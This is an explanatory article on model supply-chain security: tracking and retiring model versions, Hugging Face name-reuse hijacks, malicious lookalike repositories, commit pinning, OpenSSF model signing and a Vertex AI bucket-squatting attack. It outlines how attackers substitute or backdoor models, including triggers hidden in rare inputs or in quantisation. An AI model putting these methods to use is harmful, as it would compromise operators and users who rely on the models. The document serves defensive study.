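# Tracking, Versioning and Retiring AI Models as Security Practice

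## What it means to track, version and retire a model

Tracking, versioning and retiring AI models are record-keeping practices an organisation uses to establish where a model came from, which version is in service, and whether withdrawn versions are actually inaccessible. Software engineers have long kept similar records for ordinary programs. Records of AI models matter to security because an attack, a bad update and a change in the incoming data can all make a system give worse answers, and without records nobody can tell which of them happened.

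### From files to product

A model is stored as a set of files. Most of their size comes from the weights, the learned numbers that, together with the model's architecture (the plan of calculations that uses them), determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Developers save the weights at intervals during training, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), warns that the choice of file format affects security, because some formats let a file run its own code on the machine that opens it.

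Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers often start from a base model, a general-purpose model that someone else has trained. They fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. They may then quantise the result, rounding the weights to less precise numbers so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Chaudhuri and colleagues treat the result of each step as a new artefact that needs its own record. They also wrote that quantising loses too little precision to cause wrong predictions, which now looks optimistic. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) examines non-working quantised language models on public registries and cites research in which quantising a model triggered malicious behaviour.

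The record of who made a model, from what data and earlier models, and who has handled or changed it since is the model's provenance. Lineage is the part of provenance that identifies the earlier model from which a model derives. (Chaudhuri and colleagues use "lineage" more widely, to cover changes to the training data as well.)

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) documents the steps from a base model to a product. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, started from Kimi K2.5, a base model with 1.04 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It continued the training on data that was mostly code and added layers to make the model run faster. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts coding tasks and the training process rewards good attempts. The product adds a system message with standing instructions, a specification of how to call tools, and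 the tools themselves, which let the model edit files, run commands and search the web.

Such chains can grow long. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a public site for downloading models). One base model from IBM had 146 recorded derivatives over five generations, though only two of its eighteen direct derivatives had derivatives of their own. However, models with two or more rounds of derivation account for only 7% of downloads on the site, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).

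### What makes up a deployed version

People who use an AI product always interact with the model's weights in combination with a system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every conversation), decoding settings (the rules for picking each next word from the model's probabilities), safety filters, tools and serving software. The table below shows a record for an invented shop's customer-service assistant. The system prompt is the only part of the assistant that changes between versions 7 and 8. The last row records when each version went into service and who approved it.

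| Field | Version 7 | Version 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Alder-30B, release of 3 February | same |
| Weights in use | alder-orders-2, fingerprint 9f3c… | same |
| System prompt | No. 14: approve refunds up to £50 | No. 15: approve refunds up to £500 |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 0.2, at most 400 words | same |
| Safety filter | Card-number filter 3.1 | same |
| Tools | Order look-up, refund payment | same |
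| Serving software | Inference server 5.2 | same |
| In service from | 4 May, approved by J. Okoro | 18 May, approved by J. Okoro |

Version 8 has the same weights as version 7, so a check of the weights alone would miss a change that has multiplied the shop's exposure to refund fraud by ten. The extra zero may be a deliberate policy change, a mistake or sabotage. The shop can't tell which from the record alone, but the record does show the date of the change and whom to ask about it.

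Something similar happened to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding assistant to three changes, none of them to the weights. On 4 March the company lowered the default setting for how much the model reasons before answering. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it on every turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers, which reduced the quality of the code. Developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API saw no change. Because each fault affected different users on different dates, together they looked like one broad decline.

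Serving software can do the same damage. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. The error began with about 0.8% of requests in early August and, after a routine load-balancing change, reached 16% in the worst hour. In a separate fault, engineers removed an old workaround because they believed they had fixed the problem it was there for. The workaround had been masking a deeper bug, which could now make the software discard the most probable next word. A useful record therefore includes the reason each part is there.

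If every changed field makes a new version, there will be many versions, and a provider may reasonably keep one public name across most of them. The internal record should still list each one separately, because logging a configuration on the day it changes takes little work, far less than reconstructing it once complaints arrive.

### Three questions that depend on one another

The operator of a model is the organisation that runs it in a product, as distinct from the developer who created or adapted it. For every model in service, the operator needs to know where it came from, which version is running and whether the old version is gone.

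Hashes and digital signatures help establish where a model file came from. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. Matching hashes show only that two files are identical. Tying a file to its maker requires a digital signature, a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a given key or identity vouched for specific content. Neither a hash nor a signature is evidence that the maker's training data was sound.

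The basic precaution for the running version is pinning, which means referring to one exact version instead of a name whose content can change. With hosted models, this usually means choosing a snapshot, a dated version meant to stay fixed, over an alias, which the provider can point at a new version. Pinning does not protect against faults in the software around the weights. Anthropic's faults in 2025 were of this kind, so a customer who had pinned the right weights could still have received bad output.

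Withdrawing a model can mean several things that people often confuse. Deprecation is notice that a working model will be withdrawn. Retirement ends users' access to the model, whether or not anyone keeps the weights. Decommissioning removes the model from service entirely, including its access rights, dependencies, data and copies. Deletion removes the weights or data, and is secure only if recovering them is infeasible. Security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain advise operators to use cryptographic erasure, block erasure or overwriting on drives before reusing or discarding them (NSA, CISA and partners, 2025).

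An incomplete withdrawal leaves a legacy vulnerability, which is a known weakness that survives because an old model, prompt or piece of code is still reachable. Suppose that users could get version 5 of the shop's assistant to disclose other customers' addresses, and that the shop fixed this in version 6. If last year's phone app still connects to version 5, the fix doesn't protect people who use that app, and an attacker can exploit the weakness with just an old copy of the app.

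*Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) recommends that developers keep the tags of deprecated models, so that users can follow a model's history, and that hubs stop developers from deleting published models. Keeping the tags also makes sense for security, because investigators need the history. A ban on deletion is harder to accept when a model has a dangerous flaw. A hub could largely preserve the history and limit the danger by keeping the model's entry and hash but blocking the download.

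Failing to answer any one of the three questions makes the answers to the other two less useful. Suppose researchers find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, in the shop's base model, Alder-30B. If the shop never recorded lineage, it may know exactly which version is running but not that the backdoor affects it. It might even roll back to version 6, which has the same parent. If it knows the lineage but isn't sure which version is running, it cannot confirm that the clean replacement has taken effect. And while version 5 remains reachable, two versions are running and the shop is monitoring only one. This may be why RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, guidance from an American research institute, lists decommissioning under the design of a system as well as its operation, and lists signing and version control under every phase. Operators who don't plan for copies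 during design will struggle to find them when they retire the model.

### Why models are harder to track than ordinary software

An engineer with enough patience can take an ordinary program apart and work out what it does. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that this fails for models, because nobody can predict a model's behaviour by reading its billions of weights, and testing covers only a small fraction of possible inputs. It is also much harder to rebuild a model from its ingredients and compare the results, which is a strong check for ordinary software. Datasets change through cleaning and copying, often without a new version number, and developers often improvise training steps that no central file records.

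A derivative's parent can also be hidden. Laufer and colleagues relied on tags in each model's published metadata to draw their family trees, and about a third of the models had no model card, the document in which a developer describes a model. A missing or false tag leaves a gap in the tree, and nothing in the model file indicates the gap.

Commercial products can be vaguer still. When Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026, its announcement did not mention that the model was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, although its technical report names the base model. According to VentureBeat, a developer found the connection within hours by intercepting the product's network traffic, where the model's identifier still contained "kimi-k2p5". Cursor confirmed it, and a co-founder called the omission a mistake. Moonshot said that Cursor had used the model under an authorised commercial arrangement,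 so Cursor had failed to disclose the base model but had not stolen it. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) adds Cursor's defence that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base. A customer cannot use that figure to determine whether a flaw in Kimi K2.5 has carried over, though it may be a fair measure of Cursor's contribution. The discovery also depended on luck, because this kind of interception had been blocked for the previous Composer model, and if the identifier had been renamed, outsiders could have studied only the model's behaviour.

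Tests miss faults that rarely appear. Anthropic's bug of 26 March got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and daily use by the company's own staff because it appeared only in stale sessions. Weeks of internal testing also missed the harmful line in the system prompt. Engineers caught its effect, a drop of 3% on one evaluation, only when they removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. Nobody was trying to hide these faults, but an attacker who plants a backdoor deliberately chooses a rare input to trigger it.

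Operators who rent a model over the internet have the least evidence of which model they are using, because they receive only text and cannot compute a hash of the weights. A provider could answer a tenth of requests with a cheaper model, and no single response would reveal it. *Broken on Arrival* cites a study that found checks based on outputs alone unreliable against partial or quantised substitutes. *API-TAIL* (2026) offers a better check. It measures how surprising a batch of responses would be if the claimed model had written them, corrects for legitimate differences in settings, and counts the responses that remain odd. Its false-alarm rate stayed at or below 6.9% on 26 honest services, and in 13 of 16 test settings it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time. A dishonest provider would still have a fair chance of escaping any one audit.

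### Drift, a changed version or tampering

The law firm Foley gives the example of a factory whose AI inspection tool begins to miss defects after the vendor updates the model. One possible cause is drift, which means that a model has gradually or suddenly become less suited to the data or conditions it encounters. This could happen if the factory changed its lighting in the same week. The updated model may also be worse at this job, or someone may have tampered with the model or its training data.

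NSA, CISA and partners offer a rule of thumb that slow decline suggests drift and abrupt decline suggests an attacker. The rule is a reasonable starting point but is not enough on its own. One of their own examples of drift, a data feed switching from miles to kilometres, would happen overnight. Anthropic's faults also came on quickly with no attacker involved, and a patient attacker could make changes slowly. The rule also leaves out the most common innocent cause of an abrupt change, which is a new version.

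Comparing the live system with its record is a better way to find the cause of a problem than judging by how quickly the problem appeared. If every field and hash matches, the incoming data is the more likely cause, and the operator can measure whether it has changed. If a new entry dates from just before the trouble began, the new version is the most likely cause, and the operator can test this quickly with a rollback, meaning a return to an earlier version known to work. If a hash matches no entry, someone changed a file without recording it. That calls for a security investigation, although the cause may be a colleague's carelessness.

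This method can miss tampering. A saboteur with permission to make updates leaves an entry that looks normal, and a model that was already poisoned when the operator first computed its hash will still match that hash. For a vendor's model, the record is only as reliable as the information the vendor supplies. Foley therefore advises manufacturers to require notice of material changes before they reach production, and cautions that a vendor's own account may not be enough for a forensic investigation.

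## Abandoned model names on Hugging Face that strangers could claim

A record that identifies a model by name alone is reliable only while the same developer holds that name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) showed that after a developer deleted a Hugging Face account, a stranger could register the abandoned name, upload a different model under it, and wait for other people's software to download the replacement. Both work for Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In the cases they describe, other organisations no longer knew where their model came from because one developer had retired a model carelessly.

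### How a name changes hands

Every model on Hugging Face has a name in the form Author/ModelName. "Author" is the account of the person or organisation that published the model, and no two accounts can have the same name at the same time. The full name identifies a repository, a folder of files whose changes are recorded by the version-control program Git. To use a model, a developer writes its name into a program, often in a single line, and Hugging Face's software library fetches the latest files under that name.

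When someone deleted an account, anyone could register its name. Saraf and Balassiano illustrate the danger with an invented company, DentalAI, whose model toothfAIry finds cavities in dental images. If DentalAI deletes its account, the model disappears and requests for DentalAI/toothfAIry fail with a 404 (not found) error. If a stranger then registers the name DentalAI and uploads a model called toothfAIry, the same requests return the stranger's model.

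A transfer can lead to the same result. Suppose another company, Dentalligence, buys DentalAI and moves the model to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, even after DentalAI's account is gone. But if a stranger registers DentalAI and uploads a model called toothfAIry, requests for the old name go to the stranger's repository, which takes precedence over the redirect.

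Users get no warning of a takeover that follows a transfer, because their requests succeed at every stage without any code changes. The only technical sign is the redirect, which the software follows automatically and which disappears at the takeover. A deleted model does cause errors, but users may miss or ignore them. A program that loads the model once a month might not run during the outage, and a team whose broken program starts working again may not ask why.

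### What Unit 42 demonstrated

Saraf and Balassiano first tested Vertex AI, Google's service for building and running models. Its Model Garden catalogue lets customers deploy many Hugging Face models in a few steps, with a green tick on those Google has verified can be deployed. The researchers found several ticked models whose authors had deleted their accounts. They registered one of the abandoned names and recreated the model with their own code inside it. When Vertex AI deployed the model, the code gave them remote access to the container (an isolated software environment) it was running in. They say the container had limited scope, and they removed the code after the test.

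The same method worked on Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent service. Saraf and Balassiano gained the permissions of the endpoint, the running service that answers requests to the model. They call this an initial access point into the customer's Azure environment. An attacker's reach from there would depend on what the customer had allowed the endpoint to do, and they do not report going further.

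They also found several models with claimable names on Kaggle, a Google-owned data science site that offers thousands of models from Hugging Face, but report no takeover there. A customer of such a catalogue could receive a replaced model without visiting Hugging Face.

The researchers searched GitHub, a site where developers share code, for open-source programs that download models from Hugging Face. They extracted the model names and checked whether each author still existed. Thousands of projects, some of them well known, referred to names that a stranger could claim. In at least one popular project the name was a default setting, so a user who didn't change it might never notice which model the program was downloading.

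The two cloud tests are good evidence that a stranger could take over a name and run code on a commercial platform. The scale is much less certain. Saraf and Balassiano don't give an exact count of the open-source projects, name them or estimate how many people run them, so many may be dormant experiments. They call the problem "a fundamental flaw in the AI supply chain" in an article that also advertises their employer's AI security assessments. Their narrower claim, that a name alone is not evidence of what a model contains, doesn't depend on the scale.

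Another security vendor, Legit Security, had already described the transfer route in October 2023, under the name "AIJacking", in *Tens of Thousands of Developers Were Potentially Impacted*. Hugging Face had no public archive of former names, so Legit Security's researchers collected old model names from the Wayback Machine, an archive of past web pages, and tried each one. They found tens of vulnerable accounts. One was "sberbank-ai", which they took over. It was the former name of "ai-forever", whose models had more than 250,000 downloads in total.

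The Information's *Watch Out for Model Hijacking* reported a Legit Security co-founder's claim that hundreds of thousands of developers' apps were at risk through the ai-forever models. A download count cannot support that figure, because a single app can download a model many times.

### Whether attackers have used the method

No public report appears to document a real attack through a reclaimed name on Hugging Face. Attackers have instead succeeded with lookalikes, malicious repositories whose names or descriptions resemble those of a genuine model.

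In May 2026, an account called Open-OSS copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal information in text, and added malware that stole data from Windows computers. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the fake reached about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the attackers probably inflated the number to make the repository look trustworthy.

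*Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes a second campaign, which began in September 2026. The security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories across seven accounts, disguised as small test versions of the Qwen2 language model. The most popular had 28,412 downloads by 28 October. It contained only a program that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's machine, and no model. Pluto Security estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000.

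Attackers may not have bothered with abandoned names because, as these campaigns suggest, a new account and a plausible description are enough to find victims. But a lookalike works only if somebody picks the wrong model, while a reclaimed name also reaches programs whose developers picked the right model years ago. A reclaimed name would also be more useful against a particular company whose code is public. The lack of reported cases is therefore only mildly reassuring, particularly because victims of a takeover after a transfer would see nothing unusual in their downloads.

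### Pinning to a commit

Saraf and Balassiano recommend three precautions. The easiest is to pin each model to a commit, a saved state of a repository that Git identifies by a hash computed from the files and the history before them. The developer adds this hash as the "revision" in the line of code that fetches the model.

If a stranger then takes over the name, the new repository's commits have different identifiers, so the pinned request finds no match and the download fails. An attacker who copied the original repository with its history might restore the old commit, but it would still contain the original files. To serve other files under the same identifier, the attacker would have to find different content that produces the same hash. The table compares the two kinds of request.

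| State of the old name | Request by name only | Request pinned to a commit |
|---|---|---|
| Account deleted, name unclaimed | Fails | Fails |
| Model transferred, old name unclaimed | Redirect to the original model | Redirect to the original commit |
| Name claimed by a stranger | Returns the stranger's model | Fails, or returns the original files |

An outage is safer here because it makes somebody investigate. Legit Security reported in 2023 that Hugging Face's official advice was to pin for this reason. After a name changes hands, there will usually be no trusted version left under it to fetch, so SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* is a little too generous in describing pinning as a way to ensure that only the trusted version will be fetched.

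The revision has to be a commit identifier. Hugging Face's library also accepts a branch or tag name, such as "v1.0", but whoever controls the repository can create that name again.

Pinning a model's version cannot keep the model available. When Hugging Face introduced deletion through its website, it warned in *[New] You can now delete a model from the website!* that deletion is permanent. If an operator's servers download the model each time they start, the operator could lose the service at the first restart after a deletion, even if its engineers had pinned the version.

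Like any hash, a pin also can't show that the model was genuine when it was first pinned. An operator who first pins a model after a takeover will pin the attacker's version, and would need a separate check on the publisher, such as a digital signature, to notice.

Users could pin a model to a specific commit well before Unit 42's research. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) listed fetching by commit among Hugging Face's defences, and found that the defences as a group were incomplete or not widely adopted. Pinning is still optional, and the shortest code that loads a model omits it.

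### Keeping a private copy

An operator can avoid both the takeover and the outage by copying the model into storage it controls and loading it only from there. Companies often do this through an internal registry, a server that holds approved software and models. JFrog, which sells such registries, explains in its *Hugging Face Repositories* documentation how to point Hugging Face's library at an internal address by changing a few settings, so developers don't have to rewrite their programs. JFrog's *Migrate Remote Repositories* recommends storing each copied model under its Git commit identifier, which preserves a link to the exact original even if the public repository later disappears.

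The copy needs to be deliberate. A registry that automatically fetches a model under whatever name a developer requests could import a stranger's model and distribute it internally as approved. Saraf and Balassiano advise operators to scan and verify a model before copying it, but scanners can miss harmful code. Antipov reports that automated scanners on Hugging Face, from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog, did not flag the most popular fake Qwen2 repository. The scanners looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and the harmful behaviour was in ordinary Python code.

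The software that loads the copy can also be a security risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes flaws in diffusers, a widely used Hugging Face library, that let a model repository run code despite a safeguard meant to prevent it. One variant worked on models loaded from a local copy. Another relied on altering the repository in the roughly 0.3 seconds between two download requests. Pinning should have blocked that one, because both requests would have referred to the same commit. The flaws were made public in full in July 2026, but Hugging Face had fixed them in a release on 1 May, so operators with up-to-date software were protected.

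An operator that keeps a private copy also has to watch for corrections and warnings from the original developer, which no longer arrive automatically, and has one more copy to find when it decommissions the model. A private copy is probably worth this work for a model that a business depends on, but a pin is enough for an experiment.

### Scanning for stale references

The last precaution is to search an organisation's code for model names and check whether each author still exists. Saraf and Balassiano recommend searching default settings, documentation and comments as well as the main program, because model names appear in all of them. An inventory of the models in each system would make the search much quicker.

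A stranger may be able to claim a model name if the original author's account no longer exists and the name either returns a 404 error or redirects to a different author. Legit Security advises developers to replace every redirected name with the current one so that they no longer depend on the redirect.

This check works only before a takeover. Once a stranger has claimed the name, the author exists again and the request succeeds, so the scan finds no problem. An organisation that recorded the commit it originally used can still detect the change by checking whether the repository contains that commit, but one that recorded only names has nothing to compare. Scanning is therefore best used to find references that need a pin or a private copy, and it has to be repeated because an author can delete an account at any time.

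### What hubs and catalogues owe their users

Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue daily for orphaned models (those whose author account no longer exists) and marks them "verification unsuccessful", which prevents customers from deploying them to Vertex AI. This deals with the models the researchers found, but it may leave a gap of up to a day in which an attacker could register an abandoned name and make the model look as if it had an author again. Google could close the gap by also checking that the files are still the ones it verified. Saraf and Balassiano do not say whether the scan does this, and they report no comparable change by Microsoft.

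Hugging Face's position is less clear. In 2023, Legit Security proposed that Hugging Face retire old names permanently, and Hugging Face replied that it already had a mechanism for popular ones. The mechanism had missed sberbank-ai, which Hugging Face then blocked manually. Legit Security's co-founder Liav Caspi told The Information that he doubted manual retirement could scale to less popular models. Hugging Face declined to comment. Two years later, Saraf and Balassiano could still register abandoned names from Google's and Microsoft's catalogues, and wrote that the risk "still exists".

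Hugging Face does not appear to have announced a rule change since then. In *How to change your username*, a mid-2026 thread on its forum, a contributor who is not on its staff reviewed the public documentation. The contributor found a promise of redirects for a single renamed repository, but nothing on whether Hugging Face reserves an organisation's old name after a rename, or for how long. Hugging Face may have tightened its practice without saying so, but until it publishes a rule, operators should assume that a stranger can claim an abandoned name.

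The simplest rule would be never to reissue an account name that has hosted a public model. Some people would be unable to get a name they wanted. A few of them would have a good claim to it, such as a developer returning after deleting an account, but Hugging Face could handle those cases individually. This drawback seems small, and reserving the name would leave existing redirects working.

GitHub normally redirects requests for a renamed repository and warns owners not to reuse the old name. It is stricter with actions, which are reusable pieces of automation that run inside other people's projects. GitHub's *Renaming a repository* states that calls to a renamed action fail with a "repository not found" error instead of being redirected. Refusing to redirect requests for renamed models would break many programs that now work, so reserving old names looks like the better option for Hugging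 Face.

Hubs could also let programs check whether a publisher is verified. Hugging Face verifies some organisations and shows a badge on their pages, but Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* pointed out in 2024 that a program downloading a model had no way to see it. With that information, software could stop when a previously verified publisher was no longer verified, although a badge would not prove that the files were safe.

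A cloud catalogue has a stronger duty than a hub to check the models it offers, because its customers reasonably take a tick to mean that somebody has examined the model. It should tie that tick to a specific commit and deploy only that commit. If the original developer withdraws the model, the catalogue should either serve a copy it has already checked, if the licence allows, or remove the listing and notify customers who have deployed the model.

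Developers can prevent much of this themselves by leaving the old account open and empty after they transfer their models, which stops anyone else from registering the name.

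## Signing model files with the OpenSSF specification

Pins and private copies keep a model's files fixed, but a digital signature is needed to show who made them. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a Linux Foundation project, has developed a signing scheme for models called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the signing tool on 4 April 2025. The same team, from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, formalised the file format on 25 June.

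### How the scheme works

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a single signature that covers a whole model folder. The process has five steps:

1. The signer's tool computes a hash of every file in the folder, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which converts text into the numbers a model works with).
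2. It writes each file's path and hash into a list called the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest.
4. It stores the manifest, the signature and the material for checking them, such as a certificate, in one small file called a bundle. The model's own files don't change.
5. The user's tool checks the signature on the manifest, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

Signing each file separately would be simpler, but Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that users could then mix files from different releases. An attacker could pair new weights with an old configuration, and every file would still have a valid signature.

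The signature protects only the files in the folder. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) demonstrates an attack through templates and metadata, which many organisations leave unsigned because they treat them as code that will change. Signing the entire release and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack. The invented shop, for example, would have needed to keep its system prompt in the signed folder for the signature to cover its refund limit.

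### A model with three files

Suppose the shop signs its model alder-orders-2, which has three files. Someone with access to the shop's storage then edits the chat template, the file that puts a conversation into the model's input format.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash at loading |
|---|---|---|
| weights.safetensors | 9f3c… | 9f3c… |
| config.json | 41be… | 41be… |
| chat_template.txt | c07a… | 58d2… |

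The signature check succeeds because the intruder has not changed the manifest. The hash comparison then fails on the third file, and the tool rejects the model.

The intruder could try changing c07a… to 58d2… in the manifest. The hashes would then match, but the signature check would fail because the shop signed a different manifest. The intruder could also sign the new manifest with their own key. That signature would be mathematically valid, so the user would be protected only if their tool checks that the signature came from the shop's key or identity.

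The user therefore has to know in advance who should have signed the model. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the tool's documentation, explains that verification has no sensible default setting for this reason. A user gains little by copying the expected identity from the page that offers the model, because a stranger who re-registered an abandoned name could put their own identity there. The software must also refuse unsigned models, or an intruder can avoid the check by deleting the bundle.

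Red Hat ran a similar test on a real model, IBM's Granite 3.2. After Red Hat's engineers deleted the model's configuration file, verification failed with the message "Signature mismatch". The message is slightly misleading, since the signature was intact but the files no longer matched it.

### What a thief could do under each signing method

OMS lets signers choose how to prove who they are. With an ordinary key pair, the signer keeps a private key secret and publishes the matching public key. Anyone who copies the private key can sign models as its owner, on any computer, without the owner being able to tell. To stop this, the owner has to persuade every user to stop trusting the public key, and users who miss the message will keep accepting the thief's models. The tool can also sign with a key stored in a hardware device, which is much harder to copy, though a thief who controls the attached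 computer may still be able to use it.

With a certificate, a certificate authority states that the public key belongs to a particular organisation. A thief with the private key can do the same damage at first, but the authority can revoke the certificate. Revocation helps only users whose software checks for it, and the documentation for version 1.1.1 describes no such check. The tool also accepts self-signed certificates, which no outside authority vouches for.

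Google recommends a third method, Sigstore, as the default. Its free signing tools and services mean developers don't have to manage keys. The signer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and Sigstore issues a certificate tied to that identity. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore also records the signing in a public log that accepts new entries but never deletes old ones.

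A thief would have to take over the owner's account, since there is no long-lived key to steal. They could then sign as the owner until the owner regained control, and those signatures would still verify afterwards, though each would appear in the log. Sigstore advises signers to monitor the log for their own identity, and an owner who never does so may not find out about the theft.

An organisation can reduce this risk by having an automated build process sign its models. On GitHub, the signing identity includes the organisation, repository, workflow file and branch. Someone who stole an employee's account could then sign a malicious model only if that account had permission to change the workflow or its inputs.

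Google's further claim that the public log guarantees that every user gets exactly the same model goes too far. A dishonest signer could sign two versions and send them to different customers. Both signatures would be in the log, but somebody would have to notice the second one. The log also doesn't record where a file came from. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that a file uploaded to two different sites has the same signature on both.

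Sigstore still looks like the best of these methods for a developer who publishes models, because it is the only one that gives the owner a chance to notice a theft. A company that doesn't want to reveal its release schedule can run a private copy of Sigstore, but outsiders may then be unable to monitor the log.

### Signatures and build attestations

A signature shows who vouched for a set of files, and a build attestation is a signed record of the process that produced them. The main format for attestations is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) provenance. It records the identity of the build system, the instructions and parameters it used, and the hashes of its inputs, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026).

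An attestation for alder-orders-2 could record the version of the training script and the hashes of the shop's order data and the parent model, Alder-30B. If Alder-30B turned out to have a weakness, the shop could search its attestations for Alder-30B's hash to find every model that might have inherited the weakness. A signature alone would not make this search possible. Signing a model doesn't automatically create an attestation, because Sigstore's developers keep their SLSA tools for models in a separate project.

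The lack of attestations is a practical problem for quantised models. People who run models on their own computers usually download a smaller, quantised file that a third party made from the developer's weights. The developer's signature doesn't cover this file. The third party can sign it, but Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that a dishonest one could sign a backdoored file "just as validly". To link the file to the original weights, somebody has to repeat the quantisation and check that the result has the same hash.

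Liu and Tsai looked at whether outsiders could do this for the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantised models, in August 2026. Two had no usable file. None of the other 198 recorded the full software environment, including the compiler and its settings, which the test required. This is partly because GGUF has no field for that information.

The researchers then tried to recreate files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. Using only the published details, they reproduced none of the standard 4-bit files. After supplying a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact precision used for each part, they reproduced seven of eight target files bit for bit on ordinary x86 processors. Publishers could therefore make many of these files checkable by recording a little more about how they made them. A rebuild would still not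 reveal a backdoor already in the original weights.

### Who signs and who verifies

The clearest adopter is NVIDIA. It has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, and marks them with a "Signed" badge. (Sigstore dates the adoption to July 2025 in its own list, but NVIDIA is the better authority on when it started.)

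Kaggle's adoption of OMS is less clear. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated OMS, but also describes the work there as an experiment and a prototype. No announcement of a full launch appears to have followed. In the prototype, Kaggle signed each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's identity. This makes signing effortless, but if somebody tampers with a model between training and upload, the hub will sign the altered version.

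Hugging Face doesn't appear to have adopted OMS. It has long let developers sign commits with GPG, an older system based on key pairs, but few do. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* found signed commits in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories (0.21%) in 2023. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggested that the work of managing keys put developers off. Signatures were also hard to verify independently. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reported that Hugging Face did not publish its users' keys, so the researchers had to rely on the site's own display of whether a signature was valid. Those figures are old, but *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* still described signing whole releases as rare on open model hubs in August 2026.

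Red Hat is developing tools for people who use models. It released its own build of the signing tool as a technology preview on 27 April 2026, according to PyPI (2026), the public index of Python software. It also sells a product with an add-on that checks signatures before a model server starts. The add-on works with Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines.

Nobody seems to publish figures on how many users verify signatures. The closest available number is from DepScope, a site that tracks software packages, which showed 1,584 weekly downloads of the OMS tool in April 2026. Downloads are a poor measure of verification because signers also download the tool, automated systems may download it repeatedly, and one copy can check any number of models. Still, with so few downloads, routine verification with the tool is probably not widespread.

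The procedure probably discourages people from checking signatures. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, writes that producers such as NVIDIA sign models but that enforcement when operators download them "remains manual". NVIDIA's model-serving software automatically checks downloaded files against checksums, a form of hash. But to check a signature, according to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the operator has to find the model's version in a configuration file, download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate separately, and then run the tool.

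The instructions have two weaknesses. The operator verifies a separate download, so still depends on the automatic checksums for the copy that runs. The certificate also comes from the same catalogue service as the models, so an attacker who controlled that service could replace both. Operators should save a copy of the certificate when they first get it and investigate any unexpected change.

### Would a signature have stopped the Vertex AI hijack?

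In June 2026, Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* described how an attacker could replace a customer's model while it was being uploaded to Google's Vertex AI. Google's Python software first copied the model to a storage bucket, a file container whose name is unique across Google's cloud. If the customer hadn't chosen a bucket, the software generated a name from the customer's project ID and region, and if a bucket with that name already existed, it used that bucket without checking who owned it. An attacker who knew the project ID, which is often public, could create the bucket first and wait for the customer to upload a model.

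In Unit 42's test, the attacker's program detected the victim's 601-byte model file 0.8 seconds after it arrived and had replaced it with a malicious 2,945-byte file by 1.4 seconds. Google's service read the replacement about 2.5 seconds after the upload. Because the file used a pickle-based format, which can run code as it loads, the attacker's code ran when the victim deployed the model. It stole credentials that could read other deployed models in the same Google-managed project.

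Google fixed the flaw by adding random characters to the default bucket name on 31 March 2026 and a bucket ownership check on 15 April. Unit 42 saw no sign that attackers had used the method, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Unit 42 doesn't discuss signing, but the details of the attack suggest that verification at load time would have caught the swap. If the victim had signed the model before uploading it, the replacement would not have matched the manifest, and the attacker could not have produced a valid signature without the victim's key or account. The server would have rejected the file without running the malicious code.

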